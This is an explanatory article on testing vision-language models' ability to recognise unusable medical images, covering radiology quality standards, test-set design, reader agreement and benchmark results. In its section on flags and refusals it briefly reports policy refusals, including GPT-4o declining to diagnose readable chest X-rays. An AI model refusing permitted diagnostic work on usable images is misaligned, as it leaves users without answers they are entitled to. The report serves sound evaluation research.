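# Recognizing unusable images: testing medical and driving vision-language models

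## What an unusable image is and what experts do with one

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test VLMs on X-rays, body scans and photographs of the eye, and on images from car cameras. In both settings, some images are unusable because blur, noise, darkness or a bad crop has left too little information to answer the question being asked. Radiologists call a study *nondiagnostic* when it cannot answer its clinical question, and they report it as such instead of guessing. Testers need to know how experts handle unusable images before they can check whether a VLM does the same.

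An MRI scanner builds its picture from signals it gathers over several minutes, so a child who moves during a brain scan spoils more than one spot in the image. Faint copies of the head appear beside the real one (ghosting), edges smear, and ripples of light and dark (ringing) run across the anatomy. In *Free induction decay navigator motion metrics for prediction of diagnostic image quality*, two experienced radiologists graded children's scans and found 12% nondiagnostic because of severe motion. Motion had compromised the diagnostic value of another 12%. Adults also move during scans, though less often. In *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, 36 of 775 examinations (4.6%) contained at least one nondiagnostic sequence (one of the several series of pictures that make up an MRI examination).

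### Three verdicts

Before looking for disease, a clinician checks that the image is fit to read. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks as body part, view, type of scan, left and right, orientation, and basic image integrity. The clinician does not go on to a diagnosis if the image fails these checks. Images that pass can still vary in quality, and readers commonly grade them as adequate, limited but readable, or nondiagnostic.

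Prostate MRI has unusually explicit rules for this. De Rooij, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *PI-QUAL version 2*, give a scoring sheet for the two sequences that matter most, one showing anatomy and one showing how freely water moves through the tissue. Each sequence earns up to four points, for instance for a clearly visible boundary of the gland or for the absence of severe distortion. A scan without contrast medium is optimal if both sequences score four, acceptable if both score at least three, and inadequate if either scores two or less. The points do not add up to a total, so an excellent anatomical sequence cannot make up for a ruined diffusion sequence. (With contrast medium there is a partial exception, because a good contrast series can lift a scan to acceptable when one of the two main sequences is perfect.)

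Dias, Barentsz and colleagues (2026), in *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, recommend what to do at each level of scan quality. The radiologist reads and reports an optimal scan as usual. An acceptable scan is usable, though the team may consider a repeat; de Rooij and colleagues advise one only if the scan leaves the diagnosis in doubt. An inadequate scan should be repeated unless the cause would remain, as with metal in both hips. In that case, the radiologist documents the cause and what the team did to work around it.

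Radiologists rate the likelihood of significant prostate cancer on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equivocal. De Rooij and colleagues tell radiologists not to give unreadable scans a 3, and Dias and colleagues treat a rate of 3s above about 20% as a warning that a department may be hiding nondiagnostic scans under that score. A 3 means that the radiologist saw the gland but is unsure what the finding is. If the radiologist could not see well enough to have a finding at all, the scan is nondiagnostic and the remedy is a better picture. A VLM that replies "possibly abnormal" to a scan full of noise makes the same mistake, because it reports an uncertain finding instead of an unreadable image.

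The verdicts are less formal in general reporting guidance. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, the radiologist should name, where appropriate, anything that may have made the examination less able to detect disease or to clear a healthy patient, which corresponds to the report with caveats. If something prevents an answer to the clinical question, the radiologist should say so and suggest further studies where they would help. De Rooij and colleagues go further and want the report to give the cause for each sequence, for example that air in the rectum distorted the diffusion images.

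Experts may also give a negative result much less weight when the image quality is poor. In ultrasound checks of people at high risk of liver cancer, the examiner gives one score for findings and another for visibility. Under the American College of Radiology's *LI-RADS US Surveillance v2024 Core* (2024), a patient with a negative scan normally returns in six months. If visibility was severely limited, the patient returns within three months or has a different kind of scan.

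The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme (2013), which photographs the retinas of people with diabetes in England, calls images *ungradable* if they are too poor to grade for disease. Its current rules, updated in March 2026, recognise only two levels of quality, adequate and inadequate, and define them by what a grader can see. In an adequate photograph centred on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, the fovea must be more than two disc diameters from the edge (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), and fine third-generation vessels must be visible near the fovea. Every set of photographs goes to a grader, whatever its quality.

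A grader can detect disease in an inadequate set of photographs but can't use the set to rule disease out. If the set shows no disease, or only mild or stable disease, the software of the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme issues a "U" grade, and the patient may go on to new photographs, an examination at a slit lamp (a microscope with a bright light) or a hospital eye clinic. If the grader can see disease serious enough to refer, the patient gets the referral grade despite the poor photographs.

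### Usable for what?

Whether an image is usable depends on the question being asked about it. A blurred chest X-ray may clearly show a large effusion (fluid around the lung) while hiding a pea-sized nodule. A radiologist can use it to answer a question about the effusion, but should decline to say whether the lungs are free of nodules. A tester who labels images without considering the question will therefore get some of the labels wrong.

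Some quality scales specify which conclusions an image can support. *ESR Essentials* explains that on the older, five-point version of the prostate scale, a scan that scores 3 is good enough to rule in a significant tumour but not to rule one out. One clear view of a tumour is enough to confirm it, but ruling one out requires a clear view of the whole gland. The four-point scale for heart scans in *Coronary CTA Amidst the COVID-19 Pandemic* has a "moderate" level with the opposite limit, at which motion leaves the image good enough only to rule out a significant narrowing of the arteries. Measuring the narrowing requires a better image. For liver ultrasound, Radiopaedia's *LI-RADS US surveillance* describes a middle visibility level at which findings under 10 mm may be hidden.

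Even an inadequate scan can be useful for some purposes. De Rooij and colleagues note that a large tumour is sometimes visible on an inadequate prostate scan, clearly enough for a doctor to target it for biopsy without delay. The same scan can still mislead doctors about how far the cancer has spread, which affects treatment. It would therefore be wrong to call the scan unusable for targeting the biopsy, but right to call it unusable for judging the cancer's spread.

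### How a VLM produces an answer

A typical VLM works in roughly these steps. A component called an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A further component converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then processes patches and question together as one long sequence and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

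*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of candidate *i*, and the sum runs over all candidates. The program picks a candidate, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

The probabilities always add up to one, whatever the picture contains. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model chooses among three whole replies, rather than word fragments, to answer "Is there pneumonia?". "No" scores 2, "yes" scores 1, and "the image is unreadable" scores −1. The formula gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If a black rectangle replaces the X-ray, the encoder still turns its patches into numbers, the scores change somewhat, and the probabilities again add up to one. Every step still produces an output when the image is blank. "The image is unreadable" is scored like any other reply, and it has to outscore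 the others to appear.

Whether a model says that an image is unreadable depends on its training. If it has learned from many examples that pair an unreadable image with a reply saying so, the score of that reply should rise when the image is black. If nearly all its examples pair an image and a question with an answer, it may answer from the wording of the question. A model's *language prior* is what it can guess from the wording alone. These guesses can be quite good, because a question about pneumonia, for example, implies that someone suspected it.

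The tester's instructions can also rule out the reply. If the model may answer only "yes" or "no", the invented scores above become 73% for "no" and 27% for "yes", and a reader can't tell from them that the image was black. Some models have this restriction built in. BiomedCLIP, a model for biomedical images, gives only a probability for each category on a preset list, so Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, had to leave it out when they measured how often models flag a ruined scan.

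Adding a "none" option does not by itself solve the problem. Khan and colleagues showed 17 models small grids of medical images and asked which panel, if any, did not belong. The odd panels had faults such as a wrong body part or a flipped picture, so the test measured basic checking and offers little evidence about blur or noise. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right on 68.9% of the items with an odd panel but on only 2.9% of those without one, because it nearly always picked a panel. The best model averaged 63.2% across the test's formats, against 88.4% for a human expert, though the leading models of 2026 were not among the 17.

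### Seeing, judging and saying

Tests of VLMs on bad images measure at least three abilities: detecting that a picture is blurred or noisy, judging whether the flaw is too severe to answer the question, and mentioning the problem when the user has asked only about disease. Published scores do not always make clear which ability was measured.

Noticing a flaw in an image is a separate skill from judging how much it matters. Researchers working on heart scans for *Segment-Level Evaluability of Dedicated Non-ECG-Gated Coronary CT Angiography* recorded image quality and evaluability as separate variables, and did not let the quality score decide whether a stretch of artery was evaluable. Radiographers, who take the images, often notice a flaw and overestimate its importance. The *AAPM task group report 305*, on rejected X-rays, cites a study by Rosenkrantz and colleagues in which 93.1% of rejected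 chest X-rays contained enough diagnostic information. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* points out that repeating an X-ray means more radiation, more staff time and a later diagnosis. A VLM that rejected every grainy X-ray would make the same mistake as these radiographers, yet it would get a perfect score on a test containing only unusable images.

Experts do not always agree on which images are unusable. In the stroke study, the share of scans in which a reader noted motion ranged from 11% to 25% across five readers. Kjelle and Chilanga (2022), in *The assessment of image quality and diagnostic value in X-ray images*, asked 81 radiographers to keep or reject the X-rays in 30 cases. On average, they kept 43% of the images in the category "Reject". Only 15% of those invited took part, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, testers can expect experts to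 disagree about borderline images, and a model that disagrees with one expert about such an image has not necessarily failed.

A VLM can detect that an image is damaged without reporting it, which is easiest to see when only the instructions change. Cheng and colleagues asked models whether scans showed disease, without hinting that some of the scans were ruined. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 5.1% of the brain scans with one kind of severe artefact when restricted to a bare category such as "diseased" or "normal", and 62.9% when allowed to answer freely. The scans and the model were the same, so the low figure cannot mean that the model was unable to detect the damage. It might have flagged even more if asked directly about image quality.

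### Flags, abstentions and policy refusals

A model may give no diagnosis for several reasons, only some of which involve the image. A *quality flag* is a reply that says the image is too poor to answer from. An *abstention* is any reply that withholds an answer because of uncertainty, whether or not it cites image quality as the cause. A *policy refusal* is a reply that declines to answer because of rules or caution, and the model would give it even for a perfect image.

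| Reply to "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" | What it is |
|---|---|
| "The film is too blurred to tell. Please repeat it." | Quality flag, and also an abstention |
| "I can't say with confidence either way." | Abstention without a flag |
| "I'm not able to interpret medical images. Please consult a radiologist." | Policy refusal |
| "The film is somewhat blurred, but the right lower lung looks abnormal." | An answer with a caveat |

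Only the quality flag lets the user know what to do next. In a clinic, that is usually to take another picture, while a moving car needs a safe fallback immediately. An abstention without a reason doesn't show whether a better image would help. A policy refusal is the response most likely to mislead a tester, because on a ruined scan it looks like good judgement. Testers can check for this by asking the same question about a clean scan, since a model that refuses there too was not responding to the damage.

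Cheng and colleagues sorted replies by hand into four classes: normal, abnormal, any flag of poor quality, and refusals on ethical grounds or advice to see a specialist. On severely damaged scans, only the flags counted as successes, which keeps refusals from inflating the result. On readable scans, they counted both flags and refusals as wrong diagnoses, which had a large effect on GPT-4o. On chest X-rays with mild motion, it caught 80.9% of the diseased cases when it had to give only a category and 33.1% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues attribute its decline on chest X-rays to more frequent refusals, and they concede that these may be responsible behaviour rather than proof that the model could not do the task. Because the third class includes "any" reply that flags poor quality, it could also include replies like the last one in the table, which mentions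 blur but still gives a diagnosis.

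## Choosing and labelling the test images

To count quality flags fairly, a tester needs both images that experts could answer questions from and images that they could not. Public collections hold mostly clean images, so the tester has to make or find bad ones, then ask experts which are unusable.

### Making bad images or finding them

The easiest way to get a bad image is to damage a clean one with software. Adding random values to the pixels gives noise, averaging neighbouring pixels gives blur, and cropping removes part of the anatomy. For MRI, software can also add a bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers 40 kinds of damage, 28 of them specific to medical images, such as the streaks that metal causes in a CT scan.

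Damaging a clean image with software lets the tester increase one kind of damage in small steps while keeping the patient and the finding the same. The clean version shows whether disease is present.

Real image damage is more complex than simulated damage. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) tests programs that outline structures on MRI scans. It simulates motion blur by smearing the finished image along a line of 3 to 13 pixels, which does not reproduce the ghosting and ringing that occur when a patient moves.

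Flaws in real photographs tend to occur together, whereas corruption software often applies one at a time. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, had crowdworkers label 39,181 photographs that blind people took with the phone app VizWiz. Of the photographs too poor to recognise, 71.0% had blur and 71.2% had bad framing, so at least 42% had both.

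Images that were bad when taken have realistic mixtures of faults, but they are scarce. Ominde, Sande and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, report only 2 uninterpretable images among 2,716 chest X-rays of children in Kenya. Gloe, Borisch and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for quality assessment of axial T2-weighted prostate MRI*, had to search for poor scans. They gave priority to examinations whose reports mentioned both "T2" (the sequence they were studying) and "motion", then added 237 that at least one of four early versions of their software had rated poor. Even then, radiologists called only 119 of the 1,412 scans (8.4%) uninterpretable. A tester can copy the report search, but letting software choose the images is risky because it will over-select the kinds of damage it already recognises.

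Naturally bad images also lack a clean version, so there may be no way to know what they should have shown. If the hospital repeated the scan soon afterwards, the second scan can show this.

Nárai, Hermann and colleagues (2022), in *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset*, avoided this problem by spoiling real scans on purpose. They scanned the heads of 148 healthy adults three times, once lying still, once nodding five times and once nodding ten times. The faults therefore come from real movement, and nearly every spoiled scan has a clean counterpart from the same person. Because the volunteers were healthy, the set can test whether a model reports a ruined scan as normal or reports a tumour that isn't there, but not whether it misses a real tumour. The set also covers only one kind of movement.

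No one would dispute labelling blank and black images unusable. If a model reports pneumonia in a black image, it is probably relying on its language prior. However, these images don't test whether the model can judge how much damage makes an image unusable. A model could flag every blank or black image and still give a diagnosis from a very noisy one, so a test set needs only a few of them.

Testers of driving models have the same options, from software fog to frames from a camera with a dirty lens.

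### What "severity 5" means

A corruption suite is a fixed set of damage recipes, each at several strengths, that researchers apply to existing images so that they can compare models. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, built one called MediMeta-C. They started from five sets of images: blood cells under a microscope, mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. To these they applied seven kinds of damage:

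- Gaussian noise (grain over the whole picture)
- impulse noise (scattered stray pixels)
- motion blur
- zoom blur
- changed brightness
- changed contrast
- pixelation

Each of the seven kinds of damage has five severity levels, which makes 35 damaged versions of each image and 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 test sets.

The purpose of the suite is to measure robustness, meaning how well a model keeps giving the right label as images get worse. For each kind of damage *c*, Imam and colleagues add up a model's error rates *E* over the five severity levels *s* and divide by the same sum for a baseline model, OpenAI's CLIP:

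CE*c* = Σₛ *E*ₛ,*c* / Σₛ *E*ₛ,*c*(baseline)

The correct label is always that of the clean image, even at level 5. Models are therefore scored as if the answer were still visible, and they get no credit for declining. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) later used MediMeta-C to study how VLMs judge image quality, but the level numbers alone do not show which images should be flagged. Imam and colleagues argue that their image damage is realistic, citing pixel statistics and the shift it causes inside a neural network, but neither measures whether a doctor could still make the diagnosis.

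In many suites, a severity level is a software setting. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* sets its strengths so that level 3 represents moderate clinical damage and level 5 represents severe damage that clinics rarely see. But an image with rare damage can still be readable. The same setting also harms some images more than others. A 13-pixel smear covers about 5% of the width of an MRI slice 256 pixels wide, but less than 1% of the width of an X-ray 1,670 pixels wide. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), an earlier suite, helps with this problem by using separate settings for each dataset.

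Cui and colleagues instead define severity by how much the damaged image differs from the clean one. They measure this with SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. Their software searches for a setting that brings the SSIM to 0.90–0.98 for level 1, and so on down to 0.50–0.59 for level 5, though some kinds of damage never reach level 5.

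This makes the levels easier to compare, but SSIM does not depend on the question being asked. A small black patch over a lung nodule hardly changes the SSIM of the whole X-ray but makes it unusable for a question about that nodule. Heavy grain can lower SSIM a lot while leaving a large effusion easy to see.

Automatic quality scores do not reliably identify unusable images either. Chiu and colleagues ran five programs for scoring image quality on the VizWiz photographs, and the scores of recognisable and unrecognisable photographs overlapped heavily. Those programs are old, and newer ones may do better, but someone who can read the images still has to decide at what point they become unusable. Radiologists did this for MedQ-Deg, a benchmark discussed in a later section.

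### Asking readers where the line is

The tester shows each image to expert readers and asks whether they could answer the question from it. The readers should not know how badly the image is damaged. In a study by Nárai and colleagues, neuroradiologists who did not know how much the volunteer had moved rated each scan good, medium or bad, where "bad" meant unusable for clinical diagnosis.

The label has to cover the image and the question together. The World Health Organization (WHO) standard that Ominde and colleagues used for children's chest X-rays does this by grading each X-ray by which findings a reader can still judge. An adequate X-ray lets the reader judge consolidation (a dense patch in the lung), pleural effusion, and fainter changes that the standard calls "other infiltrate". A suboptimal one lets the reader judge consolidation and effusion but not other infiltrate, and an uninterpretable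 one allows none of the three.

VizWiz is an early precedent from outside medicine. The app, released in 2011, let blind people photograph something and ask a question about it aloud. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned 31,173 of these questions into a public dataset with ten crowdsourced answers to each. They told the crowdworkers to write "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor to answer from, for instance all black or too blurry, and "unanswerable" if the answer was not in the picture. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the answers were one of these two labels. The models they tested are long out of date, but the distinction between the two labels is still useful.

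Chiu and colleagues later added labels for six flaws, such as blur, darkness and a finger over the lens. Their crowdworkers also marked whether they could recognise the content, and 14.8% of the photographs were labelled unrecognisable. Only 58.7% of the questions about those photographs were unanswerable. A photograph may show what colour a shirt is, for example, even if nobody can make out the shirt's pattern. Loose labelling may also explain part of this result, because two votes out of five were enough to label a photograph unrecognisable.

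Only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable photograph. In many of the others, the photograph was presumably clear enough but did not show what the person had asked about. A tester who used every "unanswerable" item would therefore mostly be testing something other than image quality.

Later researchers often did not do the same. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reports that studies have left out blind people's poor photographs or treated them as edge cases, although only 46% of the photographs in one sample of 265 showing medicine packages were legible.

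### How far readers agree

Experts disagree about image quality often enough that one reader's opinion makes a weak label. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of images on which two readers agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

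Suppose two readers each reject 5 of 100 X-rays, but only one X-ray is on both lists. They both reject that one and both accept 91 others, so they agree on 92%. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Despite the 92% agreement overall, the readers agree on only one of the nine X-rays that either of them rejects.

Published figures show the same gap between percentage agreement and kappa. The two main readers in the Kenyan study gave the same quality grade to 96.0% of the X-rays, with a kappa of 0.15. In *A randomised controlled trial comparing three clinical administration strategies*, Kristiansen, Thomas and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists judge whether CT scans of the lung arteries were diagnostic. The radiologists agreed on 99% of the ratings for the main artery, with a kappa of 0.33, and on 96%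 across all the arteries, with a kappa of 0.03. Only 0.5% of the ratings in the trial were nondiagnostic, which is too few to tell from these low kappas whether radiologists can recognise a ruined scan.

Gloe and colleagues give a better estimate, because their search found more poor scans. Four experienced radiologists rated prostate scans from 0 (uninterpretable) to 3 (more than adequate). Their weighted kappa averaged 0.738 across pairs of readers, which the researchers call substantial agreement. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so 0 against 3 counts nine times as much as 0 against 1.

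When they reduced the scale to nondiagnostic (0 or 1) or diagnostic (2 or 3), kappa fell to 0.606. A disagreement between 1 and 2 is small on the four-point scale, but it changes the label on the two-category scale. The two-category kappa matters for a test of quality flags, and it suggests that experts will disagree about a fair number of borderline images.

Readers seem to disagree partly because they have their own standards. In *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction*, readers who rated scans twice largely agreed with themselves (kappa 0.815 to 0.952). Agreement between pairs of readers was lower (kappa −0.036 to 0.705). Practice on shared examples should narrow such differences. The four prostate radiologists first agreed on ratings for 16 reference scans, and the two neuroradiologists in the nodding study aligned their ratings on 100.

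The readers should also be people who would have to answer the clinical question. At one of the hospitals in the prostate study, the technologists who ran the scanner repeated 73 of 116 scans that radiologists considered diagnostic. Gloe and colleagues attributed this partly to caution.

When readers still disagree, the tester can take the median rating, as Gloe and colleagues did, or bring in a third reader, as Kristiansen and colleagues did. For a test of VLMs, leaving disputed images out of the main score is safer, though it makes the test easier than real work. The tester should therefore report how many images the readers disputed and show the model's replies to them separately.

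### Images the model should not flag

The *detection rate* is the share of unusable images that a model flags, and the *false flag rate* is the share of usable images that it wrongly flags. Clean images are enough to identify a model that flags everything, because its false flag rate will be 100%. Identifying a model that flags every visible flaw requires damaged images that are still readable, because such a model would have a perfect detection rate and no false flags on a test made up of only clean and ruined images.

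The readable control images need the same kinds of damage as the unusable ones. If all the unusable images had blur and all the readable ones had noise, a model could get a perfect score just by detecting blur. An easy way to make these controls is to apply the same software damage at lower strength, as Cheng and colleagues do with the weak artefacts in their test. Natural examples are also common. Among the VizWiz photographs with bad lighting or something blocking the view, crowdworkers found just over 40% unrecognisable, so more than half were still recognisable.

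An X-ray rated suboptimal under the WHO standard can serve as its own control. The model should answer a question about effusion but flag the image when the question is about other infiltrate. A model that flags the image for both questions detects the poor quality but not whether that quality prevents an answer to each question.

### A small test set, worked through

A small test might put one question, "Does this chest X-ray show a pleural effusion?", to a model with each of 170 images.

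| Type of image | Number | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | Answer |
| Software damage, still readable | 40 | Answer |
| Software damage, unusable | 40 | Quality flag |
| Naturally poor, still readable | 20 | Answer |
| Naturally poor, unusable | 20 | Quality flag |
| Blank or black | 10 | Quality flag |

The clean X-rays come from 40 patients, 20 with an effusion and 20 without. The tester assigns ten X-rays, five with an effusion, to each of four kinds of damage: noise, motion blur, cropping, and blur combined with noise. Software then damages each X-ray at five strengths, producing 200 damaged images. The mildest crop trims the shoulders, and the strongest removes the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects.

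Naturally poor images take more work to find. At the rate in the Kenyan study, a tester would have to go through about 27,000 X-rays to find 20 uninterpretable ones. The tester instead searches radiology reports for complaints about image quality and collects perhaps 80 candidates from other patients.

Three radiologists who regularly read chest X-rays practise together on 16 extra images. Each then goes through all 320 test images alone, in random order, at the size the model will receive. Versions of the same X-ray appear in different sessions, so that remembering the clean version does not help. For every image, the radiologists first record whether they could tell if there is an effusion, and then say whether they think there is one, guessing if they have to.

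An image counts as unusable only if all three reviewers reject it, and as readable only if all three accept it and give the right answer. If no clean version of the image exists, they must give the same answer instead. From the five damaged versions of each X-ray, the tester picks one readable and one unusable image at random. If an X-ray has no readable version or no unusable version, the tester changes the strength of the damage and asks the radiologists again.

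The tester can use the guesses to check the "unusable" label. Half of the 40 X-rays show an effusion, so a radiologist who sees nothing useful in the unusable versions should guess about 20 right. Luck alone would produce 28 or more correct guesses less than 1% of the time, so a score that high would mean that the images still carry some information and that the tester should damage them more.

The tester discards any "clean" X-ray that a radiologist rejects, and any image with arrows or writing that reveal the answer. Disputed images go into a separate set. The tester scores the blank and black images separately because they are easy to flag, and including them would raise the detection rate.

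That leaves 60 unusable images for the main detection rate. If a model flags half of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a model that usually flags unusable images from one that rarely does. Comparing kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, would take many more images of each. With ten unusable images of each kind, a model that flags seven of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

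## Asking the model directly about image quality

The simplest way to test a VLM on bad images is to ask it about image quality directly. The tester shows it a scan and asks whether the scan is clear, what is wrong with it, or whether the hospital should repeat it. The model doesn't have to make a diagnosis or mention the problem unprompted, so the test measures only whether it can detect the damage and judge how bad it is.

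*Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedQ-Bench, which asks models directly about the quality of medical images. It has 3,308 items from five kinds of imaging: MRI, CT, endoscopy (camera views from inside the body), histopathology (tissue under a microscope) and photographs of the retina. About 41% of the items use real clinical images, 34% use images damaged by software, and 25% use images that AI programs generated or reconstructed. The items cover more than 40 quality attributes, including noise, which can affect any image, and problems specific to one kind of imaging, such as metal streaks in CT or uneven staining of tissue.

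### Detecting the damage

MedQ-Bench includes 2,600 multiple-choice "perception" questions, which ask whether an image has a flaw ("Is this image clear?"), what the flaw is, or how severe it is. Liu and colleagues gave the questions to 23 models, to non-experts, and to experts (imaging technicians and PhDs in medical imaging).

| % correct | Yes or no | Which flaw | How severe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
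| Human experts | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.3 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 65.8 | 67.2 | 65.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7 | 59.8 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| Non-experts | 67.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 28.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 |

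GPT-5, released in 2025, scored highest among the models, 6.5 points above the non-experts and 13.5 below the experts. None of the models released in 2026 beat it. GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5 at naming flaws and grading their severity, but it scored 18 points lower on the yes-or-no questions, which put it below the non-experts. Google's and Anthropic's newer models also scored lower on those questions than their predecessors, Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.1%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (71.5%). The cause is unclear, and the scores don't show whether the newer models missed real flaws or reported flaws that weren't there. Those errors would have opposite effects on a test of quality flags.

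Mild damage was the hardest to assess. Models averaged 72% on undamaged images, 67% on severely damaged ones and 56% on mildly damaged ones. Results also varied a lot by type of flaw. GPT-5 got 24% of the MRI questions and 39% of the endoscopy questions wrong, but it failed 95% of the questions about air bubbles, 90% of those about glare and 85% of those about blood.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DrVD-Bench*, found a similar unevenness. Their benchmark has 7,789 questions about medical images, of which 591 concern image quality. Some ask about noise that software added, and others ask about artefacts, which are features of the picture that don't come from the patient's anatomy. Zhou and colleagues set the noise by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

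PSNR = 20 log₁₀(*M* / *e*)

Here *M* is the largest possible pixel value and *e* is the typical error per pixel (the root mean square). The typical error is about 2% of the brightness range at their mildest setting (35 decibels), about 6% at 25 decibels, and about 18% at their most severe setting (15 decibels).

| % correct | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, noise | 92 | 99 | 45 |
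| CT, artefacts | 52 | 64 | 51 |
| MRI, noise | 80 | 94 | 42 |
| MRI, artefacts | 51 | 45 | 55 |
| X-ray, noise | 67 | 88 | 46 |
| X-ray, artefacts | 70 | 70 | 51 |
| Ultrasound, artefacts | 50 | 50 | 53 |

On MRI scans, GPT-4o scored 80% on noise, where random guessing scored 42%, and 51% on artefacts, where guessing scored 55%. The artefact test had only 84 questions, so the four-point gap could easily be luck, and GPT-4o probably did about as well as guessing. One likely reason it did better on noise is that noise affects the whole picture, while an artefact such as a ghost of the skull can pass for anatomy. Testing with noise alone would have overestimated most of the 19 models in the study, which date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models may do better.

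### Rating the damage

In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer asked 16 open models to rate the quality of the images in MediMeta-C, which software had damaged in seven ways at five strengths. Each model had to reply with only a score from 1 to 5. They gave the models no examples or extra training.

Pixelation had the largest effect, lowering the average rating by 20.6%, from about 3.33 on clean images to 2.65. Changes in brightness had the smallest effect, at 0.8%. The effect also varied by image type and model. Pixelation cut the ratings of OCT scans by 34.4% on average, and one model, MedGemma-27B, lowered its ratings of pixelated retinal photographs by 67.7%.

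Some models gave damaged images higher ratings than clean ones. InternVL-14B rated mammograms from a calcification dataset 31.4% higher after stray pixels were added. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that models may mistake this noise for clinical features, since calcifications can have a similar texture. If so, the noise could also lead a model to report disease.

The researchers also checked whether the damage changed the numbers that a model computes from an image before it replies. For each kind of damage, they averaged these numbers over the clean images and over the damaged ones, then measured the distance between the two averages:

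*d* = ‖*ē*(damaged) − *ē*(clean)‖

Pixelation gave the largest average distance (49.3) and brightness the smallest (6.2). Pixelation also affected the ratings most, and brightness least. This suggests that the models detect the damage internally, but it doesn't prove that the internal shift causes the lower ratings.

These ratings do not give a detection rate, because MediMeta-C has no expert labels for which images are still readable. Models that barely lower their ratings when brightness changes may have failed to detect the change, or their ratings may be correct because the change did little harm.

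There is no obvious score below which an image should be called unusable. Average ratings of clean images ranged from 1.52 for LLaVA-Mistral-7B to 3.99 for MedGemma-27B. A hospital using LLaVA-Mistral-7B would reject most clean images if it treated every score below 3 as unusable. It would have to set a separate threshold for each model, using images that experts had already labelled.

### Good, usable or reject

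The other 708 items in MedQ-Bench ask for a written description. For a single image, the model describes the image in three to five sentences and ends with a verdict. "Good" means no significant problem, "usable" means minor problems that do not compromise diagnosis, and "reject" means damage so severe that the hospital should repeat the scan. These definitions don't clearly cover a scan that has serious faults but is still useful for answering some questions. Other items show two images and ask which is better.

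GPT-4o grades the descriptions by comparing each one with a description that experts agreed on. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities:

- completeness: whether the reply covers what the experts mentioned
- preciseness: whether it avoids contradicting them
- consistency: whether the verdict follows from the description
- quality accuracy: whether the verdict matches theirs

To check GPT-4o's grades, three specialists scored 200 replies. Their agreement with it, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.774 for completeness to 0.985 for quality accuracy.

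On single images, GPT-5 scored highest among the models, with 5.68 points out of 8 against 6.50 for human experts. It trailed the experts most on completeness (1.20 against 1.52) and preciseness (1.12 against 1.48). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest model scores for the verdict, at 1.56 each, close to the experts' 1.62.

The verdict scores are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o gives one point out of two for a verdict one step away from the experts'. A model that calls a "reject" image "usable" therefore earns half marks for accepting a ruined scan. A model that always answered "usable" would average at least 1, since "usable" is never more than one step from the right answer. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, averaged 1.06.

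The average doesn't reveal how often a model gives exactly the right verdict. If *a* is the share of exact matches and *c* the share of two-step errors ("good" for "reject" or the reverse), then:

average score = 1 + *a* − *c*

An average of 1.56 could mean that 56% of verdicts matched exactly and the rest were one step off, or that 78% matched exactly and the rest were two steps off. Calculating a detection rate would require counting how many of the "reject" images the model rejected.

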